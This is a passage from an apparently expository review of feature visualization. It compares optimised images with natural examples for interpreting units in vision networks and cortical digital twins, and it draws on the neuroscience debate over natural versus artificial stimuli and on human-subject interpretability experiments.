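They draw the sample with a diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion, and at each step push the image in the direction that raises the response. They tried this on 100 DINOv3 features extracted with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO, the fixed-magnitude method of Fel's group, and with a method that optimises the text prompt of an image generator, with all three at similar levels of response. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept,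 on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the set. All six gave the new method the highest average rating, although the people's margins over MACO ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points. The new method also scored highest on two automatic measures of image quality.

None of these measures shows that the images represent more accurately what the unit responds to. When Zhou and colleagues switched to a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, one quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Both scores were still higher than MACO's, even though a prior made entirely of faces must be wrong for many of the features. Zhou and colleagues accept that their natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. Khosla and Wehbe make a similar complaint.

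Researchers have good reason to stay near natural images if they want to know what a unit responds to in ordinary use. That reason doesn't apply when they are looking for inputs that make a model fail, because a strange pattern with a huge response is then what they hope to find.

### Do optimised images take the same path as photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes optimised images the same way it processes photographs. If an image optimised for the "cat" unit contains what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

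They used an image classifier called Inception-V1 and made images for units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They picked 10 classes at random, made 10 optimised images for each with the 2017 method of Olah's group, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. At each of 138 layers and sublayers, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They then placed the optimised images on a scale set by the photographs:

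similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

In this formula, r_opt is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity would be 0.25. A value of 1 means optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

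The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a difference in the earliest layers alone, since an optimised image can have odd edges and colours and still show the right object. But the similarity was also missing in many middle layers. The rise near the end offers limited reassurance, because the image was optimised to activate a unit in the last layer, and different paths through the network can lead to similar activations there.

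Geirhos and colleagues used two other photograph collections, one of which has no classes in common with ImageNet, to test whether the images failed because they were unlike anything in the training data. In all but the last few layers, activations were still much more similar between same-class photographs from these collections than between optimised images and photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although optimised images may be far more unfamiliar than these photographs.

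The test covers one network, one visualization method and one kind of unit, and it compares whole layers. An image packed with cat eyes and no background would activate many units differently than cat photographs do, yet it could correctly show that the cat unit responds to eyes. A misleading image can also pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

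"Don't Trust Your Eyes: On the (Un)reliability of Feature Visualizations" shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer represent how its units respond to ordinary images. The paper recommends using optimised images to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as natural examples.

### What a researcher must already know about the network

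Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what optimised images can guarantee. Suppose a researcher knows a unit's strongest and weakest inputs and its response to each, and wants to predict its response to a new input. A guess halfway between the minimum and maximum responses is never wrong by more than half the range. If the researcher knows nothing else about the unit except that it belongs to a neural network, no way of interpreting the images guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the new response is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

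The proof relies on pairs of functions that reach the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs. For example, a unit with a single input between 0 and 1 might have its lowest response, 0, at an input of 0 and its highest response, 1, at an input of 1. The response could stay close to 0 until the input is almost 1, or it could rise close to 1 when the input is only slightly above 0. At an input of 0.5, these two possibilities differ by nearly the whole range.

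Even knowing that the unit is linear isn't enough. Consider two linear units that each read two pixels, with values between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

g(x) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

The units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. This example depends on how the researcher limits the input. The best input shows only which weights are positive when each pixel has its own limit. If the researcher instead limited the length of the whole input, f and g would have different best inputs, each a scaled copy of that unit's weights.

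Of the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input allow a researcher to predict the response to a new input exactly from the optimised images. If the researcher knows that the response changes slowly enough with the input, they can at least use the images to predict whether a new response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

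These are worst cases. The theorem doesn't give the share of units in trained networks that would mislead a viewer this way, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. In experiments, people who study optimised images do better than chance at picking which of two photographs strongly activates a unit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those units may have behaved as the viewers assumed. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which units will behave as expected.

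### The strongest image and the clearest one

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies feature visualization to a model of the human cortex. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a video model. For each of seven visual regions, Bladon and Bent searched for a greyscale still image that maximised the average predicted response in the region minus the average elsewhere. They ran each search from five starting points.

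| Region | Usual preference | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense fields of small edges and swirls |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much like V1, with slightly more junctions |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Noticeably larger patterns |
| V4 | Curves, shape fragments, colour | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's patterns |
| Middle temporal area | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks, as in a long exposure |
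| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines |

The place area's images were the most consistent across starting points but also the hardest to interpret, and Bladon and Bent decline to call them scenes or architecture. The early regions were hard to separate. The image optimised for V3 had a predicted response of 0.25 in V4 and only 0.18 in V3.

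Even where the content was recognisable, the images were not typical examples of it. The best greyscale image the search found for the face area had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The figure for a drawing was 0.039. The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing, but the gap is large.

Among the images for the face area, the one with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like. Fine texture may explain this. A colour version of the search produced an image with a slightly higher response, 0.343, but adjusting the three colour channels also laid a fine pink and teal texture over the face. This kind of texture raises the predicted response without looking like anything, so an image with a higher response can be less recognisable.

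This makes it hard to choose a single picture to publish. Bladon and Bent recommend inspecting several runs and choosing by eye. In their main figure they replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face the method had produced, which they disclose in the caption. That is fine for an illustration, but it is weak evidence that the face area's images look like faces, because the image was selected for looking like one. A fairer figure would show every run with its response, as the rest of theirs does, or use a selection rule fixed before looking. Deciding when to stop the search raises the same problem. For the images in one figure, Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of steps that looked best, and they remark that there is no principled way to choose it.

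### The twin's optimum or the neuron's?

Bladon and Bent didn't show their images to anyone in a scanner, so their results describe TRIBE v2 and not the cortex. Any search on a digital twin carries the risk that its results hold only for the model. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) notes that such methods are limited by how well the twin matches the neuron's selectivity. Researchers usually judge that match by how well the twin predicts responses to images it wasn't trained on.

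A good prediction score doesn't guarantee that a model's optimal image for a neuron is correct. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima and Beyeler, 2026) compared a family of digital twins of the mouse's primary visual cortex, all trained on videos from freely moving mice. Twins with comparable scores could differ substantially in the tuning of their internal units. Two twins that predict a neuron equally well may therefore give different optimal images for it.

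One precaution is to drop the neurons that the twin predicts badly. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) kept only macaque neurons whose predicted and average recorded responses had a correlation above 0.4 on new images. This left 84% of the neurons in V1 but only 52% of those in V4. The threshold is lenient, because at a correlation of 0.4 the twin accounts for only 16% of the variance in a neuron's average responses.

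The remaining check is to show the image to an animal or person and record the brain's response. Walker and Sinz did this in mice, and *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports a test in people, in which images optimised on a model reliably drove fMRI responses in the regions they targeted. A result like this rules out the possibility that the image excites only the model. It doesn't show that no other image would drive a stronger response, or which part of the image matters.

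Testing an optimised image on the real neuron doesn't remove the influence of the prior, and neither does searching with live responses. Rose and colleagues searched without a digital twin, but their images still came from a generator that had learned to reconstruct pictures from CaffeNet's activations. The bird-like image that Wang and Ponce evolved did excite its recording site, but the site didn't need a bird. An experimenter with only one generator could discover this by erasing everything except the curve of the neck and recording again.

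## Natural against artificial stimuli in sensory neuroscience

Neuroscientists disagree about whether to start with natural or artificial stimuli. Natural stimuli are photographs or films of real scenes. Artificial stimuli, such as spots, bars, gratings (regular stripes) and random noise, have properties that the experimenter chooses. An experimenter who reduces a picture of a bird to a curve, for example, replaces a natural-looking stimulus with a simple artificial one. In December 2005, Nature Neuroscience published an essay for each side.

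### The 2005 exchange

In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argue that natural stimuli are vital for understanding sensory processing. They see the goal as explaining how neural circuits handle what an animal meets in its environment, which requires knowing how neurons respond to natural input. Most ideas about sensory processing, however, came from simple stimuli that varied in a few chosen properties.

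The case for natural stimuli is stronger if evolution has adapted neurons to natural scenes, because a cell might then respond to a feature differently inside a scene than outside one. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, looked for such a difference in the cat's V1. They found that similar features excited the cells in photographs and in random patterns, but the same amount of a feature produced a larger response in photographs.

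Rust and Movshon (*In praise of artifice*, 2005) agree that a complete model should predict the response to any stimulus, including a natural scene. They object to using photographs as the main tool for building that model, because the properties of a photograph vary together. A cell that fires at a photograph may be responding to one property or to another that usually occurs with it.

Suppose a cell responds to only the left of two neighbouring pixels, so its weights are (1, 0). An experimenter estimates the weights by averaging many images, counting each in proportion to the response it produced. In random noise the pixels are independent, so the average is proportional to the true weights, (1, 0). In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.8, the average is proportional to (1, 0.8), and the right pixel seems to matter almost as much as the left.

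If the cell is linear, the experimenter can measure the correlation in the photographs and remove its effect. If nobody knows how the cell works, the experimenter can separate the cell's contribution from that of the photographs only by first assuming some form for the computation the experiment was supposed to reveal.

Rust and Movshon also appeal to history. The standard models of V1 around 1985 were a single linear filter for simple cells and the energy model for complex cells. Researchers later found that these models lacked several things:

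- extra filters in many cells
- controls that adjust a cell's sensitivity to the prevailing brightness, contrast and timing
- adaptation to recent contrast
- suppression by stimuli outside the receptive field
- realistic timing of spikes

According to Rust and Movshon, researchers discovered all of these mechanisms with artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings, not with natural images. They argue that when a model fitted to photographs predicts badly, the most likely reason is that it leaves out these mechanisms. They add that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the updated model couldn't capture. However, they acknowledge that nobody could yet fit the whole updated model to an individual cell, which weakens this point.

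They would use photographs to test a finished model. If the model failed, the experimenter would return to artificial stimuli to find what it was missing. They make an exception for higher visual areas, where so little is known that natural images may be the best or only way to begin.

Bruno Olshausen defends natural stimuli in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review from the same year by Carandini, Demb and colleagues, including Dan and Rust. He accepts that experimenters have avoided natural scenes because the scenes seem uncontrolled, but he expects better mathematical descriptions of them to allow more control. He points out that a cell's response depends on what surrounds its receptive field. Bars and gratings allow far too many combinations of centre and surround to test, so he would start with the surroundings that occur in nature. He also sees promise in adaptive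 techniques that use a neuron's responses to find the stimuli relevant to it.

### Why simple probes are enough for a linear cell

The case for simple stimuli rests on a property of linear systems. If a cell is linear, its response to a sum of images is the sum of its responses to each. Any image x is a weighted sum of probes b₁ to bₙ, provided the set is complete, meaning that the probes can be combined to make every possible image:

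x = c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ

f(x) = c₁f(b₁) + … + cₙf(bₙ)

So the experimenter needs to measure only the response to each probe. For the unit with weights (3, 4), a spot on the left pixel, (1, 0), gives a response of 3, and a spot on the right pixel, (0, 1), gives 4. The image (2, 5) is 2 left spots plus 5 right spots, so the unit's response to it must be 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26.

Uniform and striped probes work just as well. The uniform probe (1, 1) gives a response of 7, and the striped probe (1, −1) gives −1. The image (2, 5) equals 3.5 times the uniform probe minus 1.5 times the striped one, so the predicted response is again 24.5 + 1.5 = 26. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, 10,000 measurements would describe the cell completely.

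Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, explains why the choice of probes still matters in practice. Real neurons are at best approximately linear, and the approximation gets worse as the input gets stronger. A tiny spot has to be very bright to produce a response that stands out from the noise. A grating can produce a measurable response with a less extreme input because it varies smoothly across the receptive field.

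The method breaks down when a cell responds to combinations. Consider a unit that responds only by the amount that the sum of its two inputs exceeds 1.5:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

Each spot alone produces a response of 0, so adding the responses predicts 0 for both together, but the actual response is 0.5. Testing pairs of probes would reveal this, but 10,000 probes form about 50 million pairs, and a cell may need three or more features at once.

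Random noise seems to avoid this problem, because it mixes all the probes without favouring any. Victor notes that it has worked in the retina and V1, where many neurons have broad tuning and fairly simple nonlinearities. It misses critical aspects of selectivity in V4 and later areas, because although noise could in principle produce any image, the chance of getting a particular one is negligible.

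The chance that a noise image resembles a cell's preferred pattern shrinks quickly as the number of pixels grows. Their similarity can be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 is a perfect match. For n independent pixels, this similarity averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For a pattern of 10 by 10 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.1, and a cell that responds only to similarities of at least 0.3 will respond to about one in 800 images. For a pattern of 100 by 100 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.01, so a similarity of 0.3 is 30 standard deviations from the average and no experiment will produce it.

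A V4 neuron is more tolerant than this because it responds to many versions of its preferred shape, but even a million such patterns would make no practical difference to odds this small. A linear cell doesn't have this problem, since it responds a little to stimuli that slightly resemble its preferred one, and the experimenter can average those responses. Victor describes natural images as a shortcut to the part of the stimulus space where a narrowly tuned neuron responds at all.

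### Predicting responses to natural scenes

Carandini and colleagues assessed how well the models available in 2005 predicted neurons' responses at successive stages of the visual system. For the cortex, they reported the share of explainable variance that the models captured, which excludes variation due to noise that no model could predict.

| Stage | Test stimulus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | A spot flickering at random | About 80% of the variance |
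| Lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex | Films | The linear model captured the timing of responses but not their size |
| V1 | Films imitating natural viewing | About 35 to 40% of the explainable variance |
| V4 | Sequences of photographs | About 10% of the explainable variance |

The decline in accuracy from retina to V4 is less certain than it looks in the table. The retinal figure came from noise stimuli, and accuracy would have fallen quickly if the contrast had changed. The V4 figure came from unpublished data and a model that left out the timing of responses. The stimuli and the measure of success also differed between stages.

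The work on the geniculate nucleus supports Rust and Movshon's way of using the two kinds of stimulus. Valerio Mante, one of the review's authors, and his colleagues used gratings to measure how cells adjust to brightness and contrast. They fixed those values in a model and then tested it on scenes from Disney's *Tarzan* and on film from a camera worn by a cat in a forest. The model predicted the responses better than a linear one with the same number of adjustable values. Carandini and colleagues compare this approach to Hodgkin and Huxley's work on the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley found their equations by holding a cell's voltage at fixed levels, and probably could not have found them by injecting natural-looking currents.

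Results from V1 are more mixed. Stephen David and colleagues estimated the tuning of the same V1 neurons from gratings and from natural images. Each estimate predicted responses to its own kind of stimulus better than responses to the other. The orientations and stripe widths that excited a neuron were much the same in both estimates, but those that inhibited it differed. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) also reports that models predict retinal responses better when fitted separately to noise and to natural films.

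Darragh Smyth and colleagues found that artificial and natural stimuli gave similar results for a simple cell in a ferret. They mapped the cell with small bright and dark squares, and the map predicted a strong response to a border slightly off horizontal. They then recorded the cell's responses to 500 photographs. The photograph that produced by far the most activity contained such a border, but with light and dark reversed, so the cell fired when the photograph disappeared. The map's linear predictions correlated with the actual responses at about 0.73. This was the best result for any cell they recorded, but it still left almost half the variance unexplained.

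Olshausen is much more pessimistic about the V1 results. He and David Field estimated that as much as 85% of V1's function remained unexplained. They thought electrodes miss up to 60% of V1 neurons, because experimenters tend to find the cells that fire most. If models explain 40% of the responses of the other neurons, they account for only 16% of the whole. This estimate relies on a guess about cells that nobody had recorded, but Olshausen also has direct evidence that the models fall short. With natural films, they missed many responses altogether, and simply adjusting sensitivity can't fix that.

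Carandini and colleagues couldn't tell whether V1 contains undiscovered mechanisms. As far as they knew, nobody had yet combined most of the known mechanisms in one model and tested it on natural films, so existing models could have scored poorly because they left out known mechanisms or because others were still undiscovered.

### Errors that photographs don't expose

Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019) showed in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* that a model can score well on photographs and still get a basic effect wrong. Their data came from people rather than recorded neurons. The model imitates the stages of processing from the eye to V1 and predicts how visible a distortion, such as noise or heavy compression, will be on top of a photograph. They fitted it to people's ratings of distorted photographs in 4% of a large database, and it predicted ratings across the whole database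 better than the usual measure of image quality.

They then tested the model with stripes. A faint pattern is harder to see on a background of similar stripes than on different ones, an effect known as masking. Fine stripes should therefore be harder to see on a fine background than on a coarse one. In the model, both backgrounds reduced the response to fine stripes by the same amount. The database has no examples that show how patterns of different widths mask one another, so fitting the model to the ratings did not require it to reproduce this effect.

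The original model also lacked specific interactions between units tuned to different orientations or stripe widths. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues added these and adjusted them by hand until the responses to stripes followed the expected trend. This didn't significantly change the model's score on the photographs. Testing with a few stripes had therefore revealed a flaw that testing with photographs had missed, and suggested how to fix it.

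Similar gaps appear in recorded neurons. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) tested many neural networks as models of macaque V4. Many predicted responses to natural images almost as well as the noise in the recordings allowed, but were significantly less accurate on synthetic images. In the primate retina, *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026) found that noise stimuli, but not a natural film, revealed the fine scale at which cells combine light nonlinearly. Natural scenes contain so little fine detail that slightly blurring the film hardly changed it.

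Models trained on natural input don't always fail in this way. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) describes a network trained only on responses to natural films that still reproduced the known responses to moving bars and to chirps, a standard test stimulus that sweeps through a range of frequencies. This model may have generalised better because retinal cells have simpler selectivity than V4 neurons, although the species and the test stimuli also differed.

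### Shapes and photographs on the same units

An artificial network allows a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can test the same unit with thousands of stimuli of both kinds and its responses contain no noise. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested AlexNet with 362 white shapes on a black background, made by rotating 51 outlines that earlier experimenters had used to test V4 neurons in monkeys. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular position on an outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues looked for the same tuning in 22,096 units. In each of seven layers, they took the ten units most like V4 neurons and found which of 50,000 photographs excited and suppressed them most.

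The photographs that most excited one unit in the second layer contained lines at one orientation, and textures running roughly across that orientation suppressed it. When tested with shapes, the unit had seemed to detect a sharp point at the upper left. The eight shapes that excited it most all had such a point, and a curvature model predicted its responses to the full set of shapes with a correlation of 0.78. The pointed shapes had excited it because their long edges ran in the preferred direction.

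When Pospisil and colleagues shifted the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the overall strength of the unit's responses was still 87% of the maximum. But the correlation between its responses at the two positions was close to zero, so it now preferred different shapes. This confirmed that the unit wasn't responding to the outline of an object.

In the middle layers, units' preferences for shapes and photographs matched more closely. A fifth-layer unit that preferred shapes with a sharp point at the top also responded strongly to photographs of wolves' ears and steeples. In the last layers, the shapes had only some of the features that excited the units. The output unit for "red wolf" preferred shapes with a notch between two upward points, which fits a wolf's ears. But on average, the best photograph excited the final layer's V4-like units more than eight times as strongly as the best shape did,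 compared with about twice as strongly in the second to fourth layers. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that texture, colour and other properties also contribute to the responses.

An experimenter who used only the shapes would have misdescribed the second-layer unit and missed most of what drives the wolf unit. Using only the photographs, the experimenter could have seen that the wolf unit responds to wolves, but not that it also responds weakly to an outline alone. Pospisil and colleagues chose units for their resemblance to V4 neurons, so their results don't show how often the two methods disagree across the network.

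### Machine-generated images as a middle ground

Victor argues that natural and artificial stimuli differ less than they appear to. Researchers who use either kind want to describe a cell over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that engage its normal mechanisms. Artificial stimuli are easier to analyse because their mathematical properties are explicit. Natural images have mathematical properties too, since physical processes produce them, but researchers have worked out only a few.

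One statistical property of natural scenes is their balance of coarse and fine detail. Their power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. Victor explains this by noting that someone who steps forward into a natural scene sees another natural scene, with some objects now behind them and others looking larger. If the overall statistics must stay the same after every step, this is the only spectrum that works. The spectrum doesn't fully describe natural scenes, because images with no other constraint look nothing like real ones. Victor hopes that researchers can fill in the rest, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

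He places computer-generated images between natural and artificial stimuli. Their properties are implicit in the rules that produce them, but these rules are simpler than the processes that produce a natural scene. Such images can push neural activity beyond the range that natural images produce, so they are a demanding test for models of V4.

Simpler rules can still be poorly understood. A generator network learns its rules from photographs, and a researcher can't easily tell from its weights which properties of its images vary together. An image optimised with such a generator, like BigGAN's bird on grass, therefore has the same problem that Rust and Movshon see in photographs. A weaker prior adds fewer irrelevant features, but the search still sets contour, size, position and texture at once, and the image alone doesn't show which of them are necessary for the cell's response.

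Optimisation follows the cell's responses, or a digital twin's predictions, so it can reach patterns that random sampling would never produce. Olshausen hoped for this kind of adaptive technique, and it suits what Rust and Movshon call exploration. Once the search has found an image that excites the cell, the experimenter can rotate it, remove parts or change its contrast, and record the response to each version. These altered images are artificial stimuli in the full sense, because the experimenter makes each one to test a particular idea about the cell.

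Walker and Sinz combined the two approaches in mice by training their twin on photographs and then testing optimised synthetic images in the animal. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to Gabor patches. This suggests that V1 still needed exploring, contrary to Rust and Movshon's view, at least in a species that contributed little to the standard model.

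## Whether optimised images or natural examples help people more

A researcher who wants to describe a network unit can synthesise an optimised image for it or look up the photographs that activate it most. The photographs are easier to get, because this only requires running the network over a dataset and sorting the images by how strongly they activate the unit. Either way, a person has to work out from the pictures what the unit responds to, so several groups have tested how well people predict a unit's behaviour after seeing one kind or the other.

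### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in a network's middle layers. They used channels of Inception V1, the image classifier that Geirhos and colleagues later studied, and averaged each channel's activation over all positions. They prepared the pictures for each unit as follows:

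1. Run 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and sort them by the unit's activation.
2. Take nine photographs from the top of the list and nine from the bottom as natural reference images.
3. Synthesise nine images that maximise the activation and nine that minimise it, using the 2017 method of Olah's group with an added term that keeps the nine from looking alike.
4. Set aside two more photographs as query images, one from near the top of the list and one from the bottom.

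In each trial, the viewer sees the low-activation references on one side of the screen, the high-activation references on the other, and the two queries in the middle. The references are either all natural or all optimised. The viewer picks the query they think activates the unit strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. Trials have no time limit. In occasional catch trials, the queries are copies of reference images, which shows whether the viewer is paying attention.

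Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with natural ones. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with natural images and about 3.7 seconds faster.

Guessing makes the gap between optimised and natural images look smaller than it is. If a viewer knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses between two options in the rest, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, viewers knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with natural ones.

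A second experiment used 80 other units and 23 people, 13 of them without expertise. It also varied the number of reference images and whether viewers saw the low-activation ones.

| Reference images | Correct with optimised | Correct with natural |
|---|---|---|
| One high-activation image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine high and nine low | 72% | 91% |

People also scored higher with natural images in the other two arrangements. The score for optimised images with all 18 references was ten points lower than in the first experiment, while the score for natural images hardly changed. So the finding that natural images help more is more reliable than the size of the gap.

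Experts did no better than laypeople. Natural images helped more in most layers, including early ones, where units tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and later ones, where they respond to parts of objects. Borowski and colleagues also tested units that Olah's group had picked out as especially interpretable, to check whether published examples make the method look better than it is. Viewers did slightly but not significantly better on these units, and natural images still helped more.

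The test may favour natural images, because the queries are photographs too. A viewer can match one photograph of a striped animal to another without working out that the unit responds to stripes. Borowski and colleagues justify using photographs by arguing that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is a good reason, but the scores then measure only how well people predict responses to photographs. Predictions about unusual inputs would need a different test.

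### Covering part of a photograph

Olah's group argued that optimised images isolate the cause of a response. If so, they should help people predict how the response changes when that cause is altered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this by covering part of a photograph (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. One square covered the area where it reduced the activation most, and the other covered the area where it left the activation highest. Viewers had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, the right answer is the copy with the eyes still visible.

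Each of five groups of 50 online workers saw different references:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Nine natural images | 66–67% |
| Five natural and four optimised images | 66–67% |
| Natural images, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but the four kinds didn't differ significantly. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. Simple rules that ignore the references did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch.

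This is poor evidence for the claimed advantage of optimised images, but natural images also no longer helped more than optimised ones, as they had in the first task. The task may have limited the scores, since even the blurred photographs, which showed viewers where the important patch was, didn't help more than the others. A large square can also hide several features at once, and on some photographs its two positions changed the activation by similar amounts. Viewers tended to do better when the difference was larger.

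### More networks and harder choices

Both experiments used one network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs on nine networks. The smallest was Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some networks had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

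With natural images, viewers answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1.

Natural images helped people more than optimised ones in every network where the researchers tested both, including one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Such networks tend to produce cleaner optimised images, and viewers scored significantly better with these than with optimised images from the ordinary version of the same network. They still scored much better with natural images. The researchers made no optimised images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

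For two of the networks, the researchers then made the choice harder. They kept the same references but replaced the queries, which had been the most and least activating photographs in the dataset, with less extreme ones. The high query, for example, was now a photograph with higher activation than about 99% of the others. Scores fell sharply with natural references and came close to chance with optimised ones. When the queries were even less extreme, scores with natural references fell further.

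This test would be unfair if the unit responded to one kind of thing at the top of its range and to something else just below. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of a separate group of photographs at the top, since the number of photographs tapered off smoothly as activation rose, though what the photographs show could still change gradually. Either way, viewers who did well on the easy version had learned to recognise only a unit's most extreme photographs.

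### A computer program in place of the viewers

Testing every unit in Inception V1 with people would take over 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the viewers with a program that compares pictures. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to agree with human judgements. For each query q, the program computes

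d(q) = average similarity to the high references − average similarity to the low references

It then subtracts d for the low query from d for the high query and converts the result into a probability of choosing correctly. Suppose the high query has a similarity of 0.6 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, and the low query has 0.4 and 0.5. The values of d are then 0.3 and −0.1, and their difference is 0.4. Because the difference is positive, the right answer gets the higher probability. A unit's score is the average probability of choosing correctly over 20 such trials.

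Across the units in the 2023 experiment, the program's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.80. Noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect program to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest units from two networks before anyone had seen them, and tests with 236 new viewers confirmed the prediction.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Inception V1 had the highest average score. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from the least interpretable units, since the best units scored about the same in every network.

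The program has no description of the unit and only checks which pictures look alike. If that is enough to predict when people succeed at the task, people may often succeed by matching pictures too, without being able to say what the unit responds to. These scores come from natural examples, so they don't settle whether optimised images or natural examples help people more.

A high score also doesn't mean that a unit is useful to the network. One network scored above chance before any training, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that training first produces simple detectors of colours and shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

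### Does better optimisation help?

Most of these experiments used the 2017 method of Olah's group, so newer methods might do better. Fel and colleagues tested their fixed-magnitude method, MACO, with a version of the covering task, and analysed the answers of 174 people recruited online. Each person saw images made with the 2017 method, MACO images, MACO images with a mask hiding their less important parts, or no images.

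In a pilot test, people without any images scored 83%. The square meant to leave the activation high had often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore put it on another object or on a different part of the same one.

The study reports results as odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Compared with no images, MACO images multiplied the odds by about 2.0 with the mask and about 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images has odds of 1.5, so doubling the odds would raise their accuracy to 75%. MACO also did significantly better than the 2017 method, which was not significantly better than no images.

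Better optimisation can therefore help viewers. But the study had no group that saw natural examples, so it doesn't show that MACO narrows the gap between optimised images and natural examples. It also tested only output units, each of which stands for a known class such as "broccoli" or "peacock". A viewer who recognises broccoli in the optimised image can solve the trial by choosing the copy with more broccoli showing. Units in the middle layers often don't match a named class, and researchers need more help understanding those.

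### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) question the test in which viewers choose between two photographs, because a viewer can choose correctly by elimination. If the low-activation references all show corn and one query photograph shows corn, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit responds to.

To measure this effect, they replaced the high-activation references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Viewers should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 comparison, which included both networks, ResNet-50 had seemed slightly more interpretable, at 83% against 80%. But its score was 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer's was about 27 points above, which reverses their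 order.

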